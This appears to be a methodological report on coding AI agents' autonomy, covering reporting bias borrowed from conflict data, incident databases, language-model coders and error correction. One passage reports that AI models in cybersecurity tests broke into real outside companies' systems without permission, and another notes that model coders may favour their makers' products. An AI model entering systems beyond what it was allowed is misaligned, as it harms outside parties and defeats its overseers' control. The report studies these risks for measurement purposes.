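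A vendor's reply should therefore prompt a new check, not settle the code by itself. The coder looks for a public document or runs a test, and enters the vendor's claim in its own column if neither is possible. When a reply shows that the coders misunderstood a rule, they need to recheck that field for every product, including those of vendors that never replied. They should also recheck a random sample of the codes that vendors didn't dispute, because errors that favor a vendor are most likely to be among them. Comparisons between vendors should use both the codes from before the replies and the final codes, so that readers can see whether a vendor's relative position depends on having replied.

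## What biases come from relying on public sources?

A dataset built from public sources can be misleading even when two coders agree on every entry, because both depend on what other people chose to publish. Reporting bias arises when some facts are more likely than others to be noticed, published and found by a coder. For example, if an agent deletes a customer's files without asking, the deletion can enter the dataset only if the customer notices it and posts about it or tells a journalist, and a coder then finds that account. Similarly, a product setting can enter only if the vendor describes it on a public page and a coder opens that page.

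The losses at each stage multiply. If customers notice 80% of deletions, publicise 25% of those they notice, and coders find 90% of the published accounts, the dataset will contain 18% of all deletions (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9). Comparisons between products still work if every product has the same coverage rate. But if a second product's customers publicise 50% of the deletions they notice and the other rates are the same, its coverage is 36%. It will appear to delete files twice as often as the first product, even if the true rates are equal. Double coding can't reveal this problem, because both coders see the same published accounts.

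### Comparing news reports with military records

Researchers can rarely measure these losses, because they would need a separate list of what really happened. They had something close to one in Afghanistan, where US and coalition forces kept an internal database of incidents, SIGACTS, which recorded locations by GPS.

*On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) checked the details of news reports by matching 1,077 deadly clashes between the Taliban and coalition forces in 2008 and 2009 with events that Uppsala's coders had taken from international news. Weidmann writes on the site Good Authority that only about half of the news-based records placed the event within 15 km of its true location. Fewer people could have seen events far from densely populated areas, and the errors grew with that distance. Errors were smaller for roadside bombs than for gunfights, perhaps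 because bystanders can approach the site more safely afterwards.

Casualty figures were more reliable. The news reports and the military agreed in about half of all cases, and the news figures were not systematically higher or lower. An analysis of average deaths per reported clash might therefore be usable despite errors that would make a detailed map unreliable.

That study covered only clashes that had reached the news. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) examines which attacks get reported. Weidmann took military data that contained almost all insurgent attacks and coded which of them had appeared in international media. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to appear.

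Other researchers had asked whether mobile phones increase violence, for instance by helping insurgents organise. If phones also help journalists hear about attacks, areas with mobile coverage will look more violent in news-based data even if phones have no effect on insurgents. In a summary for the journal's website, Weidmann reports that phones appeared to increase violence in the news-based data, but that the military data showed no effect. The article's abstract makes the weaker claim that the apparent effect is "partly" due to higher reporting rates.

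Weidmann also proposed a test for places without military records. An attack that kills 20 people will probably reach the news with or without phone coverage. If phones cause violence, their effect should therefore remain when researchers look only at the deadliest attacks, but if phones mainly affect reporting, it should shrink. The effect did shrink when Weidmann applied the test to a 2013 study of Africa by Pierskalla and Hollenbach. The test isn't conclusive, though, because phones might help insurgents with small attacks more than with large ones, which would produce the same pattern.

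Hollenbach and Pierskalla, who wrote the African study, replied with further checks in *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data*. They found no strong evidence that their result was "wholly an artifact of reporting bias". Weidmann had claimed only that the bias was driving much of the effect, so both sides could be right. The reply makes it plausible that part of the original finding holds, but it doesn't establish how much.

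*Research Portfolio*, a page listing work by Andrew Shaver and co-authors, summarises a study that compared news-based datasets with administrative records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. The news-based data under-reported violence in ways that depended on its intensity, the weapon, the target and the perpetrator. When the team repeated published analyses with the news-based data, they did not find the results that leading journals had reported.

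### When several sources agree

Agreement between sources is also weak evidence that a record is complete. Price and Ball (2014), in *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict*, compared four lists of people killed in the Syrian province of Tartus. All four peak in May 2013, the month of an alleged massacre in the town of Banias. Three show very little violence before or after the peak, but the fourth shows killings rising from month to month for a year beforehand.

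A researcher with only the first three lists would have found that all three matched and concluded that the massacre was an isolated event. An aid group might then have sent staff to Tartus, believing it was otherwise safe. Price and Ball warn against treating the fourth list as correct, because it may also have gaps that a fifth list would expose.

Large events are more likely to become known than small ones, so a raw count exaggerates their share. This is called event size bias. An earlier analysis found it in Iraq Body Count, a database of violent deaths that draws mainly on the press, but wrongly assumed that the database published every source it held. *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*, by Ball and Price, corrected the mistake with fuller data for four months. Events with one victim had 2.8 sources on average, compared with 12.5 for events with 15 or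 more victims. More than a quarter of the single-victim events had only one source, so it seems likely that many others had none. Nobody can calculate how many from the source counts alone, because journalists follow up one another's stories.

Two teams tried to measure the gap directly by looking for entries from the US military's Iraq records in Iraq Body Count's other sources. Both found about 95% of the largest events. Of the killings of one person, Carpenter and colleagues found 17%, while Iraq Body Count's own team found 74%.

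The difference between those two figures greatly affects how common large attacks appear to be. Suppose a region had 100 attacks that each killed one person and ten that each killed at least 20. The large attacks would make up 9% of all events. If the press reported 95% of the large attacks and 74% of the small ones, the large attacks would make up 11% of the record, which is close enough for most purposes. If it reported only 17% of the small ones, they would make up 36%.

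Ball and Price think the true figure lies between the two, because each team matched records differently. One Iraq Body Count entry lists 35 bodies found across Baghdad on 1 November 2006. The military records for that day also contain 35 bodies, spread over 27 entries. Iraq Body Count treated them as the same people, which avoids counting a death twice. Ball and Price suspect that only some of them were, but the single entry has too little detail to confirm this.

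Researchers recording agents' autonomy will face the same difficulty when a vendor says that its agents ask before sensitive actions but doesn't specify which products or modes this covers. Applying the statement to every configuration fills many gaps in the dataset, but may record a safeguard for some configurations that lack it.

### Do more sources help?

Adding more sources helps only if they cover things that the existing ones miss. *Known unknowns* (Dietrich and Eck, 2020) compared news with other sources in Uppsala's event dataset. It found that the news severely under-reported events in African countries, and that coverage varied with a country's international trade and with local access to communication technology. The other sources contained a significant number of events that the news lacked.

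Adding more international newspapers would probably not have filled those gaps. *An agenda for addressing bias in conflict data* (Miller, Kishi and colleagues, 2022) argues that this mostly produces more reports of the same major events. It recommends choosing sources with different strengths, including local organisations and media in local languages. The four researchers work on conflict datasets, including ACLED, which uses many local sources, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but Dietrich and Eck's results support it.

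Using a different public source can greatly increase the number of events a dataset captures. In *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy*, Göbel and Steinhardt (2022) collected data on 3,107 protests in three Chinese megacities between 2014 and 2016. Social media contained 115 times as many of them as English-language international news, 74 times as many as domestic news and 10 times as many as dissident websites. Social media were especially good at capturing small, peaceful protests, but protests against the regime itself, which many researchers would most like to study, appeared to be missing because of censorship.

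The direction of a bias can also vary. In *Filtering revolution*, Baum and Zhukov (2015) studied newspaper coverage of the Libyan civil war in 113 countries and found opposite biases in democracies and non-democracies. *The problem of the missing dead*, which draws on interviews with 32 people who produced source material on South Sudan's civil war, describes biases of inconsistent size and direction. *Unreported Realities* warns that the effects of relying on media data are unpredictable in direction. Adding a fixed percentage to every count therefore can't correct for these biases.

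Miller and colleagues point out that whether a place had any violence in a year is a measure more robust to bias than the number of attacks. Suppose two districts each have ten attacks, and the press reports each attack independently with a probability of 30% in the first district and 60% in the second. On average, the press will report three attacks in the first and six in the second, so the second will look twice as violent. But the chance that the press reports at least one attack is 97% in the first district and over 99% in the second, so both will almost certainly be recorded as violent. The drawback of this measure is that a district with one attack may look the same as one with a hundred.

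### Two vendors with the same autonomy

Suppose two vendors each sell 100 configurations, 40 of which allow unattended action. Vendor A's documentation covers this permission for 90% of its configurations, and vendor B's covers it for 45%. Assume at first that each vendor documents permissive and restrictive configurations equally often.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly allow unattended action | 40 | 40 |
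| Documents show that they allow it | 36 | 18 |
| Documents show that they don't | 54 | 27 |
| Documents are silent | 10 | 55 |
| Share if silence counts as absence | 36% | 18% |
| Share among documented configurations | 40% | 40% |
| Lowest and highest possible share | 36–46% | 18–73% |

A coder who marks a capability as absent whenever the documents don't mention it will report that vendor A's products are twice as likely to allow unattended action. A second coder who applies the same rule to the same documents will get identical figures, so kappa will be 1. If vendor B then raises its documentation rate to 90% over the following year, the dataset will show its products' autonomy doubling even though the products haven't changed.

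A separate "No information" code prevents this mistake, and here it lets the coder recover the true 40% from the documented configurations. That works only if vendors are equally likely to document restrictive and permissive configurations. Suppose vendor B sells to cautious buyers and documents 36 of its 60 restrictive configurations but only 9 of its 40 permissive ones. The total is still 45, but only 20% of those documented allow unattended action. If it instead advertises its permissive configurations, and documents 36 of those and 9 of the restrictive ones, the share rises to 80%. The range in the last row, recalculated from the new counts, contains the true 40% in all three cases, but it's often too wide to rank the vendors.

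The yes-or-no measure that Miller and colleagues favour is still accurate here. In every version of the example, the documents show that both vendors have at least one configuration that allows unattended action, so a buyer who only wants to know whether a vendor sells such a configuration would get the right answer.

Weidmann's problem with phone coverage could also arise here. A researcher might ask whether large companies sell agents with more autonomy. If large companies also publish more documentation, and the dataset records an action as absent whenever the documentation doesn't mention it, company size will appear to increase autonomy even if it has no effect. The researcher could adapt Weidmann's test by repeating the comparison for actions that nearly every vendor documents, perhaps file edits. If large companies' agents look more autonomous only on rarely documented actions, documentation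 is the likelier explanation.

### Which biases probably affect agent data?

There is much less evidence about agents than about conflict. In the table, "shown" means researchers have documented the link, and "inferred" means it follows from the vendor's incentives or the conflict research.

| Source of bias | First link | Effect on recorded autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Some vendors document more than others | Shown | Inferred; too low for quiet vendors if silence counts as absence |
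| Marketing exaggerates what agents do alone | Inferred | Inferred; too high |
| Safety pages stress human control | Inferred | Inferred; too low |
| Enterprise settings sit behind logins | Shown | Inferred; either direction |
| Coders rely on English sources | Shown for conflict data only | Inferred; either direction |
| Famous products get more attention | Shown | Inferred; either direction |

Staufer and colleagues report that transparency varies substantially between agent developers. Limited documentation may partly explain why the two existing datasets rank Browser Use so differently.

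Marketing and safety pages can both describe a product truthfully and still leave opposite impressions. An advertisement might show an agent working all night, while a safety page might list the actions that need approval but omit the saved rules that turn approval off. In the one discrepancy found so far between an announcement and the documentation of Claude Code, which concerned approval for shell commands, the announcement made the product look less autonomous. This is the opposite of the expected pattern, but one case isn't enough to establish which way announcements usually err.

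Miller and colleagues note that journalists may use the word "terrorism" more readily for some groups than for others, but that coders can keep this prejudice out of a dataset by ignoring the label and recording the features of the attack. Coders of agents can similarly ignore "fully autonomous" in a brochure and check whether a person must approve a payment. This reduces the bias from loaded wording, but coders will still lack any facts that the brochure leaves out.

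Settings hidden behind logins are a particular problem for the platforms that businesses use to build agents. For these platforms, the AI Agent Index describes the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, judging from public information. An entry may overstate autonomy if the administrator's console contains a restriction that outsiders can't see, or understate it if the console contains a hidden option to remove approval requirements.

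Language could introduce a similar bias. A vendor might keep its fullest documentation in Chinese and publish a short English summary, so a coder who reads only English would enter "No information" too often. Staufer and colleagues consulted experts on the Chinese market, who could help find missing products, but their advice doesn't measure this effect. Researchers could measure it by having separate coders use the Chinese and English documents for the same product and comparing their entries.

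Well-known products are more likely to enter a dataset. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that enterprise agents typically attract fewer searches than consumer products, and that people may not search by name for an agent inside a larger product. The Index's search threshold can therefore miss widely used agents, unless they qualify because their developer is large. Journalists are also less likely to report complaints about an obscure agent from a small company.

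### AI incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm and are one possible source on how agents behave in real use. Anyone can submit reports to the best known, the AI Incident Database. Its editors link all reports about one event to a single incident, much as conflict coders do. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the database records publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm, and its editors do not rule on every factual claim. Its incident counts therefore measure only allegations that became public.

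Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) coded some of these incidents in more detail. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports 214 coded incidents, and according to CSET the total had reached nearly 300 when the work stopped. The coding ran from June 2022 to June 2024, so it can't describe the agents that companies sell now, but its autonomy field is still a useful model.

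The field asks how autonomously the technology was operating at the time of the incident. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page gives three levels:

- Level 1: the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight.
- Level 2: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it in real time.
- Level 3: the system makes suggestions, and a person actively chooses whether to proceed.

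The numbers run in the opposite direction to the L1 to L5 scale, so merging the two by number would code the least supervised systems as the most supervised. The page also defines autonomy as a system's "capability to operate independently", which doesn't quite fit the question. If a person was closely watching a system that could have run alone, the definition points to Level 1 but the question points to Level 2. The question is better suited to a dataset of exercised autonomy.

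Two annotators classified each incident independently, but their agreement doesn't make the incidents representative of how people use AI. Suppose people run an agent in 1,000 unattended sessions (Level 1) and 1,000 sessions where they approve every action (Level 3). The agent attempts 20 harmful actions in each group, and users reject 15 of the 20 they review. Even if the press reports every resulting harm, the database will contain 20 incidents at Level 1 and five at Level 3. Unattended sessions would then account for 80% of the incidents but only half of the use.

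The rule for near harm widens this gap. Under the guide, an event counts as near harm if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee who stops a fraudulent transfer. It usually doesn't count if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. This would probably exclude a rejected approval prompt and the mass deletion that Claude Code's auto mode blocked inside Anthropic. The rule is reasonable for a database meant to document harm, but it removes many of the cases in which oversight worked.

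Failures are more visible in some industries than in others. CSET coded 82 incidents under information and communication, but only three under manufacturing and two under defence. Users who see a chatbot fail can post a screenshot, whereas a factory or an army can often keep a failure private. Factories and armies may also have used less AI in those years, and the counts don't distinguish between the two explanations.

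The number of incidents tagged as involving agents could rise after October 2026 even if agents cause no more harm than before. The guide's October 2026 version expanded the database's vocabulary for agents and coding assistants. Editors may add the new terms to old records but don't have to research every old case.

### Companies that search their own records

Companies that publish their own failures provide some of the best evidence, but they can look worse than companies that publish nothing. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In August, CNN reported that Meta had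 confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during a test. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had done the same to three companies.

Ranking developers by these reports would put Anthropic first with four incidents, followed by Google and Meta, and give a zero to every developer that disclosed nothing. A zero might mean that no model broke out, that nobody checked, or that the developer kept the result private. The units also differ, because Anthropic's figure counts incidents and Google's counts companies.

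Suppose two developers each have ten such intrusions in their test logs. One reviews all of its logs and the other reviews a random fifth. If both publish everything they find, the first will report ten and the second about two. To compare them fairly, a researcher would need to know how many test runs each developer carried out, how many had internet access and how many the developer reviewed. A row for an incident should therefore record who discovered it and how.

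Companies may also disclose failures for reasons that have little to do with how their models behave. Gibilisco and Steinberg, in *Strategic Reporting*, model why a government at war might admit to killing civilians even though it loses support by doing so. In their model, the decision depends partly on whether outside organisations might investigate. By analogy, a company that gives evaluators such as METR access to its records may prefer to publish a failure before they do. Disclosures would then increase with outside scrutiny even if the number of failures stayed the same. Nobody has tested this explanation on the 2026 disclosures.

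These incidents all took place during tests, so they don't show how often customers' agents enter systems without permission, or how much autonomy customers allow. A dataset should separate them from incidents in customer deployments. CSET's scheme has separate fields for tests in controlled conditions and tests in operational conditions, but Anthropic's cases would be hard to place because the testers intended the conditions to be controlled and the misconfiguration meant they weren't. Separate fields for intended and actual conditions would let coders record both.

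## Can language models do the coding?

A dataset with 60 configurations and five actions needs 300 approval codes. Vendors keep changing their products, so rechecking every code monthly would mean 3,600 codes a year. Language models could do this reading much more cheaply than people. On yes-or-no questions about short texts, recent models agree with human coders about as well as the humans agree with one another. There is much less evidence that they can read documentation spread over many pages and work out how much autonomy a product allows.

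### Conflict data coded by software

Conflict researchers handed much of their coding to software long before language models existed. King and Lowe (2003), in *An Automated Information Extraction Tool for International Conflict Data*, tested a program that read the first sentence of Reuters reports and assigned the event to one of 157 categories. They took 711 sentences from reports connected with the wars in the former Yugoslavia, with about five from each category where enough existed. Eight graduate students agreed on the correct codes, and King and Lowe then compared the program with three trained undergraduates:

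| | Program | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct detailed category | 26% | 23–32% |
| Chose the correct broad category | 55% | 39–55% |
| Noticed an event when there was one | 93% | 80–94% |
| Recognised that a sentence had no event | 23% | 92–100% |

The program matched the students except on sentences without an event, where it usually recorded one anyway. King and Lowe considered this a minor problem because few news reports lack events and the false records seemed to be random. Such errors would matter more for product documentation, since most pages contain nothing about a given topic, such as payments. If 18 of 20 pages were irrelevant, a program with the same error rate would extract about 14 false answers.

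GDELT and ICEWS, two larger datasets that use software to code news from around the world, had further problems. In *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events*, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) followed the links in GDELT's protest records. After removing duplicates and misclassified reports, they found that only 21% of the working links pointed to a true protest. ICEWS did better. About 80% of its records that passed a keyword filter described protests, but it also contained duplicates. The average correlation between the two datasets' protest counts across Latin America was only 0.317.

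One cause was that the software coded each sentence separately, so an article that mentioned an old protest could cause it to be recorded as a new one. Software that codes data about AI agents could make the same mistake. Anthropic described its change to auto mode in an announcement, a later note and its documentation, and a program that created a record from each page would count the change three times.

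### Why accurate records can give wrong totals

Researchers often want to know what share of products falls into a category, and a coder who is usually right about individual products can still get that share wrong. Hopkins and King warned of this problem with automated text analysis in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (2010).

A model that codes more configurations correctly can still produce a less accurate total. Suppose 400 of 1,000 configurations let an agent spend money without approval. Model A codes 90% of the configurations correctly, but all 100 of its errors wrongly add a configuration to the count, so its total is 500. Model B codes only 80% correctly, but it misses 100 configurations and wrongly adds another 100, so its total is 400, the correct number. *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*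 (Jerzak, King and Strezhnev, 2022) makes the same point about methods that classify each document and then count the results.

Errors can also distort trends. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of the configurations that allow unapproved payments and 90% of those that don't. If the true share that allow them is 10%, the measured share will be 18%, because the false alarms come from a much larger group than the misses. If the true share later rises to 50%, the measured share will also be 50%. The measured rise would be 32 points, although the true rise was 40.

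### Do models follow the codebook?

A language model has seen words such as "protest" and "autonomy" many times in training, so it may apply their everyday meaning instead of the codebook's definition. Halterman and Keith raised this concern in *Codebook LLMs* (2024) after testing models on three political science codebooks, one with 142 categories, and finding that the models had trouble following the written instructions. In a dataset of agents, a model might make this mistake by counting an automated reviewer's decision as "approval" when the codebook requires a person's.

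A better codebook does help. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small models code news under PLOVER, a scheme that gives different codes to very similar sentences. For example, it codes a prisoner announcing a hunger strike as a threat, beginning one as a protest, and ending one as yielding. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights all categories equally, the models averaged 0.457 when they saw only the category names and 0.633 when they also had definitions, examples and rules for hard cases. But reversing the order of the codebook's entries, with the definitions unchanged, changed 21.2% of the codes in a subset of 312 examples.

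Newer and larger models still make many errors when a coding scheme is detailed. Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, asked eight models to sort statements from party manifestos into the manifesto project's 56 categories. The four stronger models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the same category as the project for 31% to 48% of statements and the right broad topic for 53% to 65%.

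Those results look less bad beside human ones. Li and Fang calculated from the data in Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit's earlier experiment that trained people had matched the master coding on 47% of statements in one text and 60% in another. The comparison is rough because the texts differ. The models also worked from a short prompt, without the surrounding text, and mostly with little reasoning.

Li and Fang also found the instability that He and colleagues reported. They raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0 to 0.7 on three of the cheaper models. This changed 24% to 36% of the individual codes, but overall accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. Checking only accuracy would therefore miss the instability, even though a buyer looking up one product might get a different answer from each run.

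Models do better with simpler questions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested 13 models on one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per study. The three researchers independently coded the same texts. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, agreement was low for both the researchers and the models.

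Models and people also had difficulty with the same texts. In the first group of studies, the models matched one researcher about 89% of the time when the other two agreed on a text, but only 66% of the time when those two disagreed. In one study, clearer rules raised the researchers' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64 and brought most of the recent models into closer agreement with them, although two small models got worse. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone.

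Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion applies to people who received no training and never discussed a practice round. A trained team would probably agree more often. Still, the contrast with the manifesto results suggests that a codebook for models should contain narrow questions with few possible answers, such as whether a person must approve a payment.

### Conclusions that depend on the model

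*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often hypothesis tests lead to wrong conclusions when language models do the coding. The researchers used 18 models to repeat 37 coding tasks from published studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting codes. The conclusion was wrong in about 31% of cases for the best models, which are now more than a year old, and in about half for small ones.

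Dishonest researchers could have chosen among the tested models and a few wordings of the prompt to get a "significant" effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no true effect. The risk of a wrong conclusion was also unrelated to how well human coders agreed on the task, so a high kappa between two people doesn't show that a model can safely replace them.

Baumann and colleagues judged conclusions against human codes, a standard that Nakamura and colleagues question. Some of the 31% might also have appeared if a second human team had replaced the first. But that objection doesn't account for the cases in which two models, or two wordings, led to opposite conclusions, since at most one conclusion can be right.

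In the same experiments, using 100 human codes alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model codes without a correction. But such a small sample can miss real differences. A dataset of 60 configurations is small enough for people to code in full at first, so models would probably save the most work later, when the team has to recheck every row for changes.

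### A panel of models that coded autonomy

The most encouraging result on autonomy itself comes from a study of how much autonomy developers want AI to have. For *You Shall Not Pass!* (July 2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues asked 448 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI in their work and where they didn't. The study used five levels, from no AI involvement (L1) to AI that decides and acts alone (L5). At L3, the AI's work takes effect only after the developer approves it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang use the same labels for a different scale.

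Three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) coded the answers separately. They followed a fixed series of tests, starting with whether the developer refused all AI for the task and continuing through suggestions, approval and vetoes. Each test had a list of phrases to look for, and the model stopped at the first match. The final code was the one at least two models assigned.

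Two researchers then independently recoded the answers of 67 of the 448 developers. Their weighted kappa with each other was 0.94, and their kappas with the panel were 0.95 and 0.92. Alpha for all three was 0.93, above Krippendorff's threshold of 0.800. This figure may somewhat overstate agreement on new answers, because Choudhuri and colleagues finalised the phrase lists using all the answers, including those in the check.

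Coding these answers was also much easier than coding products. A developer who writes that mentoring shouldn't be left to AI has stated the preference the researchers want to record, whereas a vendor's statement that its agent "asks before sensitive actions" is only evidence about the product, and may be incomplete or out of date. The panel also received all the relevant text in two short answers. To code a force push in Claude Code's auto mode, a model would have to find the right page, check the version and notice the exception for branches the user has named.

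Missing information was also less of a problem, because Choudhuri and colleagues dropped 412 participants whose written answers had no real content. A dataset of products can't drop every vendor with thin documentation. The alpha of 0.93 is good evidence that models can apply a clear autonomy scale to text that states a preference, but a test on products would also have to cover searching for evidence and using the "No information" code.

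### The AI Agent Index's check with GPT-5.2

Staufer and colleagues used a model to review existing entries against product documentation. For each field of each product, GPT-5.2 first searched the web for official sources. In a second request, it wrote a verified entry, rated its confidence and listed any discrepancies. A person then compared the model's entry with the original, checked the sources and made any corrections.

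Both requests included the existing human entry. The search request labelled it "Current annotation to verify" and also listed sources already known for the product. GPT-5.2 therefore had the coders' answer before it searched for evidence, so its agreement with them doesn't measure reliability, and neither does the second annotator's review.

The check was still worthwhile, because a model with web access can find pages that the coders missed. The team could make it an independent test by removing the existing entry and the known sources from both requests and running them again. For the autonomy field, this would mean rerunning the requests for only 30 products.

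### Errors to expect when models code products

Shared mistakes are the best documented of these errors. The most common mistake for all eight models Li and Fang tested was coding statements against economic growth as environmental protection. For three of the four companies, the stronger model made this mistake more often than the cheaper one (60% to 64% of such statements, compared with 38% to 51%), even though it was more accurate overall.

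Shared mistakes limit what a panel of models can achieve. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time and their perfect agreement is misleading. Choudhuri and colleagues chose models from different companies because shared training data could produce shared errors. This is a sensible precaution, but Li and Fang's models came from four companies and still shared a mistake. Their results don't show whether training data caused it or whether the category is counterintuitive.

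Models may also follow a vendor's wording, for instance by coding "Not required" because a page calls the agent "fully autonomous". The evidence is indirect. Halterman and Keith's work suggests that models can apply a word's familiar meaning instead of the definition they were given, but they didn't study vendors' claims. Researchers could test this by deleting the promotional adjectives from a page and checking whether the model codes it differently.

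Outdated knowledge is another likely problem, though researchers have not yet measured it for autonomy codes. A model trained mostly on text from before August 2026 will have learned that Claude Code asks for approval by default, and it might give that answer even when the current page describes auto mode. A tester can check for this by editing a copy of the documentation to describe a default the product has never had. If the model still reports the real default, it is answering from its training data and not from the page.

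Finally, a model may favour its own maker's products. This conflict of interest has already arisen. GPT-5.2 checked entries for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, GPT-5.5 scored Codex for Caro-Burnett, and Claude scored the autonomy of its own tool calls for Anthropic. None of these exercises tested for bias, and it isn't obvious which way a bias would go. The conflict is also hard to avoid, because Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in the Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

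### How to validate a model's codes

The double-coding procedure can also be used to test a model, with a few additions. After the pilot, the team freezes the prompt, the exact model version and the settings. Two people then double-code a fresh random sample of products without seeing the model's answers, using the same archived documents as the model. A separate run, in which the model has to find the evidence itself, shows how much its accuracy falls.

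If a model matches the final human codes in 90% of 100 independent cases, the margin of error on that rate is about 6 percentage points. With 400 cases, it is about 3 points. Both margins will be wider if the sample includes several configurations of one product.

Rare codes need extra cases in the sample. King and Lowe's program had recorded 10,605 neutral comments in the Yugoslav reports but only four apologies, so a simple random sample would have contained almost no apologies. They instead sampled from each of the program's categories and then adjusted for how common each category was.

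Leaving out that adjustment can make a poor model look excellent. Suppose a model codes 1,000 configurations and marks 50 as allowing payments without approval. People check 40 of those 50 and find that 36 are correct. They also check 40 of the other 950 and find two that the model missed. Among the checked configurations, the model found 36 of 38, or 95%. But two misses in 40 implies about 48 among the 950, and 36 correct in 40 implies about 45 among the 50 it marked, so the model found about 45 of 93, or roughly half.

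Where possible, the team should replace the names of products, companies and models with neutral labels before the model reads the documents. This reduces the influence of the model's prior knowledge of the products and any bias towards its own developer. The model may still recognise some products, such as Claude Code from a setting called `bypassPermissions`. The team can ask it to guess the product after it has finished coding, and report accuracy separately for the products it recognised. The team can also have it code the same documents with the names restored, to test whether the names change its coding.

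Each model should also code the sample several times, with the codebook's entries in a different order each time. A person should review any configuration whose code changes. Nakamura and colleagues recommend also sending people the texts on which several models disagree, which is an efficient way to find unclear rules. This can't replace the random sample, because a mistake that all the models share produces no disagreement. For some of the sampled products, the team should also run the agent and see whether it asks, in case the people and the models all relied on the same inaccurate page.

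It is hard to keep using the same model version when its maker can withdraw it. At least one coder could be an open-weight model, which the team can download and keep. In tests by Nakamura and colleagues, medium and large open models performed about as well as proprietary ones. Before replacing any model, the team should run the old and new ones on the same archived documents. Otherwise, a change of model, like a change of codebook, could be mistaken for a change in the products.

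## How can errors in the codes be corrected?

Even a careful team will publish some wrong codes and miss some facts. Statistical corrections can reduce the effect of these errors, but each needs information that the codes don't contain, such as how often the coders are wrong. When nobody has that information, researchers can still work out how much the missing facts could change their results.

### Correcting a share for known error rates

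The simplest correction applies to a share, such as the share of configurations that let an agent spend money without approval. It requires the coders' sensitivity, which is the proportion of true cases they mark "yes", and their specificity, which is the proportion of other cases they mark "no". A team can estimate both by testing a random sample of products and comparing the results with the codes.

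The coded share is a mixture of correct "yes" codes and false alarms:

coded share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (coded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose coders mark half of the configurations "yes", with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected share is (0.50 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.90 − 1), or about 0.53. This is higher than the coded share because the coders missed more true cases than they wrongly added. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers.

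The correction makes the estimate less certain. If the 50% comes from a random sample of 200 configurations, its margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If the team also estimated the error rates from 50 true cases and 50 others, the margin around the corrected 53% is about 13 points. Dividing by 0.75 enlarges any error in the numerator. For coders who do little better than guessing, the divisor is close to zero, so the errors grow much more.

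If the coded share is zero, the formula gives −13% at the error rates above, which is impossible. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check the work of transaction agents, argues that a rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without human data. A model may never answer "yes" because there are no cases to find, or because it can't recognise them.

### When error rates differ between vendors

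Suppose vendor A lists its exceptions to approval on one page, while vendor B scatters them through an administrator's guide, so coders miss many of them:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| True share that allow unapproved spending | 40% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 96% |
| Coded share | 44% | 32% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 52% | 35% |
| Corrected with each vendor's own error rates | 40% | 50% |

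Vendor A is 12 points ahead in the coded shares, although vendor B is really 10 points ahead. Correcting both shares with the vendors' average error rates widens the false gap to 17 points. Applying the same correction to both vendors can't fix a wrong ranking, because it subtracts the same amount from both shares and divides both by the same number.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a third model, grading the answers, scored it 12.7 points lower. After a shared correction, Gemma 3 was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's.

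Separate corrections removed the false confidence but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, because the grader barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity and specificity for each system in a comparison, and making weaker claims when these are low or differ a lot between systems.

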